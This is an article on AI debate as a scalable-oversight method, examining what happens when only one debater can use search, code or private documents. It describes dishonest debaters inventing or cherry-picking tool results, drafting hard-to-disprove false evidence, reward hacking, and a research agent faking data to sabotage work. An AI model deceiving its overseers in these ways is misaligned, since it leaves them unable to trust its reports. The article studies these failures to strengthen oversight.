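# Unequal access to tools, search and documents between AI debaters

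## AI debate and who can see the evidence

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way of training AI systems. They suggested rewarding debaters for winning, and hoped that with enough practice the surest way to win would be to tell the truth. Researchers call the wider problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. Training on human feedback requires someone who can tell good work from bad, which gets harder as the systems come to know more than the people who grade them.

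### The procedure

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by letting the other's false statements go unchallenged. Irving and colleagues allowed both debaters to give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign sides instead, with an honest debater arguing for the true answer and a dishonest debater for a false one.

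"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of passports, but each debater raised a fact that countered the other's last point. Bob could make his reply only because he knew, or could find out, how long an expedited passport takes.

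A second example shows how a debate can settle a question too large for the judge to work through. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her figure for one of the two halves must be false too, and Bob names that half. They repeat the step on smaller and smaller ranges until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. By watching two perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, whatever a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes). If the same judge reads a single unopposed argument instead, it can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The paper offers this as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect. The prime-counting example also puts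 nearly all the work on Bob, who has to know at every step which half is wrong.

AI debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues thought this had to be tested by experiment in each setting, and results since then have been mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people judging debates on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics improved from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some did worse.

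In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a failure known as reward hacking. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length.

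### Two gaps, and the 2018 image experiment

In all these cases the debaters are supposed to know more than the judge. A method for overseeing systems stronger than their overseers has to assume this gap. Few AI systems in 2018 were stronger than people at anything worth debating, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, as a substitute for better reasoning.

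Later experimenters created the gap between debaters and judges in several ways. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) distinguishes set-ups where the debaters are more capable models than the judge from those where everyone runs on the same model but only the debaters may read the text. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave the debaters, but not the judge, a calculator for school arithmetic problems. Carro and colleagues used a stronger model for the debaters than for the judges and hid nothing from the judges.

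An access gap between debaters exists when one debater can use a tool or read a source that its opponent cannot, whatever the judge can see. It is easy to confuse with the gap between the debaters and the judge, which is what "information asymmetry" usually means in the debate literature. Debate can still work when the judge knows very little, as long as each debater knows enough to object to the other's claims. An access gap makes it harder for the debater without access to do this.

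In the first debate experiment, both debaters saw the same evidence. Irving and colleagues took images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection, and showed each image to two debaters but not to the judge. Each debater named a digit. They then took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in all, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. The judge was a small image classifier the researchers had trained on randomly chosen pixels. A search procedure, not a language model, chose each debater's pixels by testing thousands of possible continuations against the judge.

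| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its story | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures give the share of images on which the honest debater won. The standard was demanding in the last column because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible false digits and counted the image as lost if any of the nine lies succeeded. Making the liar commit in advance had a large effect, larger than that of the two extra pixels.

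The image experiment in "AI safety via debate" is historically important, but its design guaranteed equal access and authentic evidence, which modern debates may lack. Both debaters saw the whole image, and although they could mislead the judge by choosing which pixels to reveal, they could not forge any. "AI safety via debate" states that debate works only if the revealed material cannot be a lie, since nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss when the coin stays hidden.

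They gave equal access less attention, but a second game of theirs shows why it matters. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue in ordinary language over which it is. Each may reveal one pixel, guaranteed to be accurate, to a judge who sees nothing else of the photograph. Suppose Alice says that a certain spot is green. If she is lying, Bob can reveal a pixel there to prove it, so if he doesn't, the judge may believe her. The judge could not draw that inference if Bob were unable to see the photograph. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter web account of the same work, adds that the honest player tended to win in informal play, and that the staff usually had to slow the judge's questions to give the liar a chance.

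### Same weights, different tools

Irving and colleagues worried about unequal debaters. If Alice is too strong, they wrote, she may be able to lie in ways that Bob cannot refute. They answered that symmetry is easy to achieve because both debaters can share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers still follow this practice. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both parts, giving each side different instructions and hiding its private reasoning from the other.

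Two debaters that share weights are equally able. In 2018 they were also equally informed, because all the information available to a debater was either in its weights or in the image it was given. A current model often works as an agent, calling on outside tools while it reasons, and its weights do not determine which tools it gets. Programmers using Anthropic's Claude models list the permitted tools in each request, as Anthropic's *Tool reference* explains. Two requests to the same model can therefore list different tools. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that runs two copies of one system for its research. One advises staff and cannot run any code, while the other has free use of an offline datacentre. The copies are colleagues, but if they debated each other, they would be equal in ability and very unequal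 in what they could check.

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is a fact-checking system that deliberately gives its two debaters different tools. One searches the live web and the other searches a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles, both under the same prompt template. Each debater receives its opponent's latest answer, but not the documents behind it, and then looks for further evidence with its own tool. The judge, who steps in only if the two fail to agree, does receive the documents. This arrangement is far less risky than it would be in a contest, because Tool-MAD aims at consensus and does not reward debaters for winning with a false answer.

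Three kinds of access matter most in practice, and an operator can withhold each of them in its own way.

Search is the simplest case of unequal access. A debater with a search tool can look for pages and read them in full, while one without it has only what it learned in training. Two debaters that both have search may still have unequal access. Anthropic, for example, lets a developer cap the number of searches, limit them to certain websites, block others and set a location for the results.

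With code execution, a debater can analyse data or test a program instead of arguing about what the result would be. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes a version that runs Python and Bash inside a sealed container. The judge will typically see the output, perhaps a single figure. An opponent without the tool can also read the figure, but cannot rerun the analysis with a different assumption to see whether the figure changes. Giving the opponent the tool is not enough, because they also need the program, the data and enough computing time, and an operator can withhold any of these.

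Private documents, such as a company's email or a hospital's records, are the hardest case. A model reaches them through a connection to the server that holds them, and whoever controls the server decides which debater gets access. The owner of a medical file may have a duty to withhold it, whereas an operator who withholds search is probably saving money or has not thought about it. Debate theory has mostly assumed that evidence can be shared. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes the standard model, in which the debater defending a claim announces its supporting data to both the opponent and the judge at the start. Real confidentiality would have to protect the data even if the opponent and the judge cooperated.

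### Contestability

An exhibit is anything a debater puts before the judge as evidence, such as a quotation, a search result, a program's output or a document. Its contestability is the opponent's practical ability to inspect it, find what is wrong with it, and show the judge. An access gap limits inspection, and the other two steps depend on inspection, but equal access does not guarantee that the opponent can find a flaw or show it to the judge.

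In the digit experiment, the honest debater could sometimes see the flaw in a lie but not show it to the judge. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the written stroke. The honest debater therefore could not make the obvious rebuttal to a false 8, which is to point to an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

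A debater can also fail to find the flaw in an opponent's argument. In *Writeup* (2019), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran debates between people over tricky physics puzzles. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from the weak part of their case. The researchers tightened the rules, then found a deeper problem. An argument stood unless the opponent could point to a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could make a very large argument that was slightly wrong. An opponent who was sure it contained an error, but could not say where, would lose.

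Consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent, is the natural comparison for a debate with poor contestability. The judge may be able to question the AI. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) established the usual design, in which the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, and found that judges did better with debate. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, consultancy changed people's accuracy only slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that the comparison favors debate, since hearing both sides will naturally beat hearing only the wrong side half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal therefore let the consultant defend its own answer.

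Consultancy is also how most people already use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the person overseeing a deployed model is often just deciding whether to accept one model's answer. When a debater relies mainly on evidence that its opponent cannot inspect, the judge is in nearly the same position on the point that matters, even though there are two debaters.

There are four views on what to do about this. They are based more on research into related problems than on direct study of unequal tools, so each involves some extrapolation.

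- Both debaters should work from the same evidence, as they do in the theory of Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, where debaters and judge all put their queries to one common source of answers.
- Access may stay unequal provided that someone authenticates every exhibit, for instance with software that matches each quotation to its source before the judge reads it.
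- Debaters should hold different evidence, because, as Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, argues mathematically, two debaters with identical knowledge achieve nothing that one could not achieve alone.
- The judge's own checking matters most, since Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when the judge treated its objections as claims to verify.

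## What changes when only one debater can check

A debater has a reason to tell the truth if it expects its opponent to catch a lie and refute it. When only one debater can run a tool or open a document, the other cannot catch a lie about the tool's output or the document's contents. The harm depends on which debater has access.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a medicine worked, and only one of them can analyse the trial data. If that debater is dishonest, it can invent a figure. It can also run a real analysis and distort the result, for example by leaving out that the effect appeared only in patients under forty. Or it can run many analyses and report only the one that best supports its side. The honest debater may find the reported figure surprising, but it can't analyse the data, so it has no other evidence to show the judge.

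If the honest debater has the data instead, it can run the analysis properly and report the true figure. The dishonest debater can then claim, without evidence, that the figure is made up, because the honest debater cannot prove what its tool returned.

When only one debater can check a claim, the judge may read the same transcript whether that debater reports a real result or invents one, with the other debater disputing it either way. The judge cannot avoid both kinds of error by adjusting how much to trust such reports, since more trust means believing more invented results and less trust means rejecting more true ones.

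*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes debaters trained to raise the judge's confidence in their own answer. The speaker explains that this does not lead debaters to compete by making things up, because they have to back their factual claims with evidence, such as code that a person can run. This safeguard is weaker when only one debater can access the evidence.

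Barnes and colleagues met a related problem when they tried a physics question about the odd behaviour of slinkies. Video demonstrations showed the behaviour clearly, but neither they nor their debaters could easily find an explanation for it. They dropped such questions, and wrote that they did not expect debate to work when a debater could say only that it had empirical evidence. A tool result is often evidence of this kind, and an opponent has to see it to challenge it, because there is no explanation to reason about.

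### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a debater says that its tool returned a result supporting its answer. Before hearing this, the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the tool returned such a result. A dishonest debater always says this, whatever the tool returned.

Suppose a debater reports in each of 200 debates that a tool returned a supporting result, and the report is true in 100 of them and a lie in the other 100. If the opponent can rerun the tool and exposes 80% of the false reports, 20 false reports and 100 true ones remain unrefuted. An unrefuted report is therefore true with probability 100/120, or 5/6. If the opponent cannot rerun the tool, all 200 reports remain unrefuted and the probability stays at 1/2, because the opponent is silent whether the report is true or false.

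With an exposure rate of *d*, the probability is 1/(2 − *d*).

| Share of false reports exposed | Probability that an unrefuted report is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 95% | 95% |

If limited access lets an opponent catch half of all lies, the odds that a surviving report is true only double, from 1:1 to 2:1. Catching 80% raises the odds to 5:1, and catching 90% raises them to 10:1.

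The calculation assumes that nobody disputes a true report. A dishonest opponent will, so the judge has to be able to tell a real exposure of a false report from a bare denial. An opponent that has rerun the tool can point to a different output, but one that hasn't can only deny the report. If it denies every report, true or false, the judge learns nothing from the denials, and the probability is 1/2 again. This happens when the honest debater is the only one with the tool.

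The example also assumes that the dishonest debater lies at a fixed rate, although in practice the rate would depend on the risk of being caught. If exposure loses the debate, a false report can succeed at most 20% of the time against an opponent that catches 80% of them. A dishonest debater whose other arguments give it a better chance than that should leave the lie out. If it made only half of the false reports open to it, an unrefuted report would be true with probability 10/11. An opponent without access does not deter these lies, so the access gap makes lies about tools both harder to catch and more attractive.

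### Where the check fails

To contest an exhibit, the opponent has to inspect it, find the flaw and show the flaw to the judge. Unequal access can stop them at any of these steps, and which step depends on the kind of access they lack.

When only one debater can search, the other usually fails to find the flaw in its opponent's argument. It can read the quoted passages and may remember the source from training, but the flaw is often in text it cannot look up, such as the next paragraph or a correction published a month later. Even if it remembers a source that contradicts the claim, it may fail to convince the judge because it has no page to show. It knows almost nothing about events after its training ended.

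With code, much depends on what the opponent receives. A single output figure gives it very little to inspect. If it also receives the program, it can read it and may notice, say, that the program drops every patient with a missing record. The judge will want to know whether that changes the answer. Only another run can settle this, so the opponent finds the flaw but cannot show that it matters. (Somebody else could rerun the program for the judge, which is one of the proposed remedies.)

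When documents are private, the opponent usually can't inspect them. It may not know whether a document exists, or what the next page says. Lawyers face a similar problem when they sue AI companies. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven sources of unequal access in such cases, including the model, its data and the infrastructure for studying it, and finds that one party typically has much greater access to all seven. It also explains that access to the model matters so much because it lets a party test the system on inputs of its own choosing. A party that receives only its adversary's test results cannot try inputs that its adversary avoided.

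### The slide towards consultancy

An opponent that can't inspect anything can still tell the judge that the evidence might be false, incomplete or misread. A careful judge already knows that, so the debate is little better than consultancy on the disputed point.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* formally models a debate in which one debater receives a secret witness, meaning data that would prove its claim, and the opponent does not. If the honest opponent needs only a modest amount of computation, an argument by a single AI can replace the debate with the same guarantees. Intuitively, the judge could play such an opponent's part itself. The result does not cover an opponent that can do much more computation than the judge. A real opponent may well be cleverer than the judge and notice something odd in a figure, even if it cannot check that figure.

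In experiments on code and logic problems, however, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In two pairings where critic and judge were about equally good, debate had no effect on the outcome, and the judge's rate of verifying claims fell by tens of percentage points once a critic took part. An opponent without access may likewise be no better than the judge at assessing the claims where the judge most needs help.

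Adding an ineffective opponent can make a judge less accurate. In an online write-up, Elasky and Nakasako describe a test on programming problems in which the judge accepted wrong solutions 30% of the time without reading any argument, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. The gap between debate and consultancy was concentrated in cases where both debaters were wrong, in which the judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time under debate and 62% under consultancy. They suggest that the judge saw two sides answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. Neither debater had better tools than the other, but a judge could make a similar mistake by treating an uninformed opponent's failure to refute a claim as evidence for it.

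Unequal access matters because debate has done best where the judge lacks information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), debate beat a judge answering unaided when the answer lay in a text that the judge could not read, but results were mixed on other tasks. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines the standard version of such a debate as one in which both debaters read the text. Taking the text away from one of them therefore removes a condition behind debate's clearest success. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that in consultancies with people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent that has read the text can quote the missing passage.

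Unequal access may also do more harm as AI systems improve. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* revisits the 2018 image game with a judge that receives no further training. Consultancy became less accurate as the agent grew more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed flat. But debate barely beat a simpler method with no adversary, which combined the judge's verdicts on random parts of the image. Even a fully informed opponent therefore added little in that setting.

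### What cross-examination can still do

A debater that cannot check a claim can still ask questions about it. Barnes and colleagues let a debater question copies of its opponent, each taken when the opponent made the claim. The copies cannot communicate, and the questioner may ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. A lying opponent therefore has to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself.

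The researchers designed cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. One of their dishonest debaters argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's "displacement" increases and the water spills over. The argument worked only if "the iceberg" included the trapped air in one step and excluded it in another. When cross-examined, the debater has to choose one meaning, and either choice makes one of the steps false.

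The same method can catch a careless lie about a tool. The opponent might ask several copies of the debater how many patients the analysis covered or what date is on the document. If the debater invented only the headline figure, the copies will probably invent different details, and the opponent can notice the disagreement without knowing the right answer. The method also helps an honest debater with sole access, because its consistent answers distinguish it from a careless bluffer.

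Barnes and colleagues calculate that cross-examination extends the problems a judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions. Their full argument also requires the debaters to be copies that each know everything the other knows, so that the honest debater can predict its opponent's answers and go straight to the false part. An access gap breaks that assumption. If a liar writes out a complete fake document before making its first claim, every copy of the liar will also have the document, and all the copies will agree.

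Experiments suggest that questions alone can expose many factual errors. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model question another about a claim without giving the examiner any reference text. One model claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera, then named Hymenaeus when the examiner asked directly. With a majority vote over three examinations, the method caught more than 70% of false claims, and about 80% or more of the claims it rejected were false. It caught fewer false claims without follow-up questions.

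If cross-examination exposed 70% of false tool reports and never rejected a true one, the formula above would give an unrefuted report a 77% chance of being true. That is probably too high for a debate. The models in these tests were answering trivia questions and had no reward for giving consistent answers, and the examiner could draw on its own knowledge of the subject. Even so, Cohen and colleagues found in a sample of transcripts that when the examiner accepted a false claim, the other model had usually given further wrong answers under questioning. They suspected that these errors were consistent with one another, so the examiner had no contradiction to find.

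Software can generate the questions systematically. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) breaks a model's explanation into simple statements and turns them into yes-or-no questions, each with the answer the model should give if it is consistent. This needs only the explanation, so an opponent without access could do the same. But a dishonest debater can prepare for such questions. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) uses several AI roles to draft false evidence, flag anything that conflicts with well-known facts and revise the evidence until it is hard to disprove. A debater with sole access to a tool could do all of this before it spoke.

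### The nearest experiments

The calculator experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues is the closest debate research has come to testing tools. They gave some of the AI agents a calculator for 100 school mathematics problems, but never gave one to the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku each took part with and without the calculator. DeepSeek-V3 took part only without it because its tool use proved unreliable.

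They measured how far each procedure rewards honesty, using what they call the agent score difference:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an agent argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after an agent argues for that one. They come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. If the judge puts 80% on the true answer after hearing the honest agent and 60% on the false answer after hearing the liar, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The reported results use the Brier score, a squared-error measure, instead of logarithms to avoid infinite values. That version simplifies to 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false)) and runs from −2 to 2.

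| Procedure | ASD (Brier version) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.229 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 |

Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored far lower than the judge alone, possibly because talking with the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate. Debate's advantage is smaller than it looks, since its best score corresponds to an average probability of about 86% on the true answer, compared with 81% for the judge alone.

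The experiment does not measure the effect of giving only one debater the calculator. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report no such match, and their table of results pools all the agents. The calculator could hardly have decided such a match anyway, because it does not expose conceptual mistakes. The researchers asked for wrong answers based on mistakes of this kind, such as reading "4 more than last time" the wrong way round, because they knew the agents could do arithmetic.

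Jeong and colleagues paired unequally equipped agents while testing their fact-checking system, Tool-MAD. They sampled 200 claims from each of four collections, varied which agents could search Wikipedia or the web, and measured the percentage of claims classified correctly.

| Tools held by the two agents | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVERITEC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None and none | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
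| Wikipedia and none | 65.5 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| Wikipedia and Wikipedia | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Web and none | 60.5 | 43.0 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| Web and web | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 62.9 |

Giving Wikipedia to one agent brought most of the benefit of giving it to both. But web search added only about 3 points on average when one agent had it, and nearly 8 more when both did. On FEVER, the pair with one web searcher scored slightly below the pair with no tools, although Jeong and colleagues write that tools helped consistently. With 200 claims per collection, a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

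These results show the harm done when one agent is merely uninformed. Tool-MAD is designed to reach consensus, so neither agent had a reason to invent a result or deny a true one, and a judge with the documents could easily have spotted a bluff.

No published experiment appears to have set an honest debater against a dishonest one and given a tool to only one of them. Researchers have mostly varied what the judge has. Carro and colleagues kept the debater the same and changed the judges. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the debates were about fictional worlds. Both debaters could read the full descriptions, and the judge could ask a limited number of yes-or-no questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) observes that in much of the experimental work the debaters have differed only in who speaks first. It recommends having one debater propose a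 solution and the other look for flaws, but this would give them different tasks, not different access.

The missing test would not be hard to build. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues already had agents with and without a tool. They would have needed to have these agents debate each other, giving the tool to the honest side in half the debates and to the dishonest side in the rest. They would also have needed to use questions on which the tool's output separates the true answer from the false one, and to count how many false reports the opponent exposed.

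## The case for giving both debaters the same evidence

The simplest remedy for an access gap is to give both debaters the same tools and documents. On this view, an operator should do so before relying on any other safeguard, because the main proofs that debate works assume that an honest debater can look things up. Ideally, the debaters would share an evidence pool, a body of material that both can read and that all exhibits must come from.

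### What the proofs assume

Theorists of debate represent outside evidence as an oracle, a source that the parties can query and that answers in one step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, count human judgement as part of the oracle, along with search results, sensor readings and the output of other programs. In their definition, debater A argues that the answer to a question is yes, debater B argues that it is no, and both can query the same oracle as the judge. A protocol works if it meets two conditions, for some probabilities *c* > 1/2 > *s*:

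- If the answer is yes and A is honest, A convinces the judge with probability at least *c*, whatever B does.
- If the answer is no and B is honest, A convinces the judge with probability at most *s*, whatever A does.

"Whatever B does" covers both an opponent with unlimited computing power and one that never queries the oracle. The theory therefore allows for a dishonest debater without access, but it gives no guarantee for an honest debater without access. It also needs a judge who can make a few queries, so that the judge can check an honest debater's true report when the opponent simply denies it. Probably the best argument for equal access is that the operator doesn't know in advance which debater will be honest, so the only safe course is to give access to both.

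Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, debate can check any computation with a manageable (polynomial) number of steps while the judge makes only a fixed number of queries. They give the example of a model that drafts a legal contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would need to read only a few sentences of the contract, however long it was, because the debaters would have read the rest.

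An opponent matters most where outside evidence comes in. Several classic theorems show how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful prover, but they fail once the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover efficient checking by making two provers compete. (Li and colleagues cite newer work that manages with one prover in special cases, for instance when the computation can tolerate some wrong answers from the oracle.)

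The theory fits human judgement better than it fits documents. During training, a debater "queries" human judgement by predicting how a person would answer, and only the judge's queries go to an actual person. Two debaters with the same weights make the same predictions, so shared weights give them equal access to this part of the oracle. But no model can predict a hospital's records or yesterday's news from its weights. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have the operator trust A's output unless B points out a flaw. The operator would therefore trust the output even if B had no way to look for a flaw, just as if B had looked and found none.

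Later protocols keep the assumption of equal access. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. All parties have access to the question, the oracle and the method for breaking claims down.

### Access in the debate-based safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to build one on debate, and it does not explicitly require equal access to tools or documents. It does address ability, since both debaters come from the same trained agent. It also addresses computing power. The debater that estimates probabilities may need more computation than its opponent, but only by a polynomial factor. Because the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate for its main guarantee,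 it also assumes that both debaters share an oracle, though it does not list this among its key assumptions.

This matters for the research agent in the sketch, which works in its offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. A version of the same model, trained as a checker, debates whether the paper contains untrue claims. The developers hold several of these debates and use the paper only if it passes all of them. Buhl and colleagues list faking experimental data among the ways the agent could sabotage research. If the checker sees only the finished paper, it may be unable to tell a faked figure from a real one, and more debates about the same paper would not help.

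Debates also cover the agent's individual actions while it prepares the paper, which partly addresses the problem. Those debates could catch a fabrication as it happens, provided both debaters can see the files and program output involved. Developers could also copy the code, data and logs before the reset and give the copy to both sides of the final debate. The reset exists partly to stop successive runs of the agent from coordinating, so later runs should not be able to read the copy.

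### Sampling the evidence

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol that shows more exactly what an opponent can do with access. In their example, an AI called Alice has written a paper in quantitative social science, and a second AI, Bob, looks for flaws in it. Alice claims that one of her statistical assumptions is justified. They agree to accept this claim if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice has to identify those papers.

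Suppose Alice claims that most of 300 papers support her, and says that 200 of them do. If her claim is false, at most 150 do, so she has misreported at least 50 of the 200. If Bob checks one of the 200 at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie. After ten independent picks, his chance is at least 1 − (3/4)<sup>10</sup>, about 94%, and it would be the same for 30,000 papers in the same proportions.

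Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support her. One false entry would overturn her majority, but a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. The protocol lets him object that the claim is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he is right. Li and colleagues think this restriction is natural. If fuzzy human judgement has to settle each piece of evidence, an argument that fails when any one piece is wrong deserves suspicion.

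They measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Suppose a liar chooses at random which entries to falsify, always falsifying enough to change the conclusion but spreading the lies to keep each entry's chance of being false as low as possible. If the liar can keep every entry's chance down to 1/4, but no lower, ρ is 4. That is its value when Alice claims 2/3 of the papers. It is 50 when she claims 50 of 99, and *n* for an argument with *n* steps that must all be true. The calculation also gives the probability with which Bob should pick each entry to find a lie at least 1/ρ of the time, without knowing beforehand which entries are false.

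Most arguments have more than one level. When Bob picks a paper, Alice may have to break her claim about it into sub-claims, and Bob picks one of those. After *d* levels, the judge checks a single small claim directly. Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> in each run, so the number of runs he needs grows roughly as ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. Checking everything would take *q*<sup>*d*</sup> checks, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each step.

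| Levels | ρ<sup>*d*</sup> with ρ = 4 | ρ<sup>*d*</sup> with ρ = 50 | Checking all of 99 sub-claims per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 99 |
| 2 | 16 | 2,500 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 64 | 125,000 | 970,299 |

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better than ρ<sup>*d*</sup> if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for it.

Bob can pick papers using only Alice's list and the majority rule, but somebody has to open them. If Bob has access, he can open ten himself and show the judge one that Alice misreported. If only the judge has access, the judge has to open all ten. For an argument with three levels and ρ = 4, a 95% chance of catching a lie could take about 190 such checks. If neither has access, Alice can lie without being caught, however she divides up her claim. Bob's access therefore mostly saves the judge's time, which debate is supposed to economise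 on.

Bob also needs access to check whether the list is complete. Alice could leave out 150 papers that contradict her and describe all the rest truthfully. The protocol assumes a person can easily verify that the sub-claims together settle the original claim. This is reasonable for a sum, but nobody can confirm at a glance that a list of papers covers a whole field. If Bob can search, he might find one of the missing papers.

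An honest Alice needs access even more than Bob does, because she has to answer all the sub-claims correctly at each level, while Bob only has to choose among them. If the operator doesn't let her open the papers, she can lose while defending a true claim.

### Building a shared pool

An operator can build a pool in advance, give both debaters the same search tool, or make each debater hand over whatever it finds.

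A fixed corpus is the easiest kind of shared evidence to control. The organisers of Touché 2025, a competition in argument retrieval, gave entrants a collection of arguments and a search system for it. Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar (2025), in *DS@GT at Touché*, entered six language models, each of which retrieved ten documents per turn and had instructions to argue strictly from them. The organisers measured the quality of the responses, which Miyaguchi and colleagues describe as covering, among other things, whether claims are accurate and well supported. The six models' pass rates ranged from 2% to 31%, compared with 100% for the organisers' own simple baseline. The opponent was a simulated user who wanted debating practice, so the debates were not contests over the truth, but the results do suggest that a common corpus won't by itself keep debaters to the evidence.

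If both debaters have the same search tool, they can find material that nobody thought to collect beforehand. The operator has to give both the same permitted websites and limits, and preferably the same saved copy of each page, since pages change. Even then, they will usually read different things because they type different queries.

The strictest arrangement is a disclosure rule, which requires each debater to share everything it retrieves before the other replies. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking system that works this way. One agent splits a long answer into single claims. Three others, playing roles such as critic or news author, discuss whether each claim is true, and a final agent takes a majority vote. When one of the three runs a search, the system adds the query and the result to a store that every later speaker reads. No agent may repeat an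 earlier query.

A rule requiring debaters to disclose all their searches and results would help an opponent more than access to the same search engine would. The opponent would see each result in full, not just the sentence the debater chose to quote. It would also see the searches that turned up nothing useful, which would make selective reporting much easier to expose.

Ning and colleagues compared three rules for when agents must search. Under the free rule, each agent decides before its first statement whether it is confident enough to skip the search. Under the mandatory rule, every agent searches first. The adaptive rule begins like the free rule. If all the agents agree after one round, the discussion ends; otherwise, they must search before a second round. The table gives the F1 score for identifying false claims, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the system misses false claims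 or rejects true ones.

| Collection of claims | Free | Mandatory | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-Bench | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| FacToolQA | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| BingCheck | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| FELM-WK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| FactEval-CN | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

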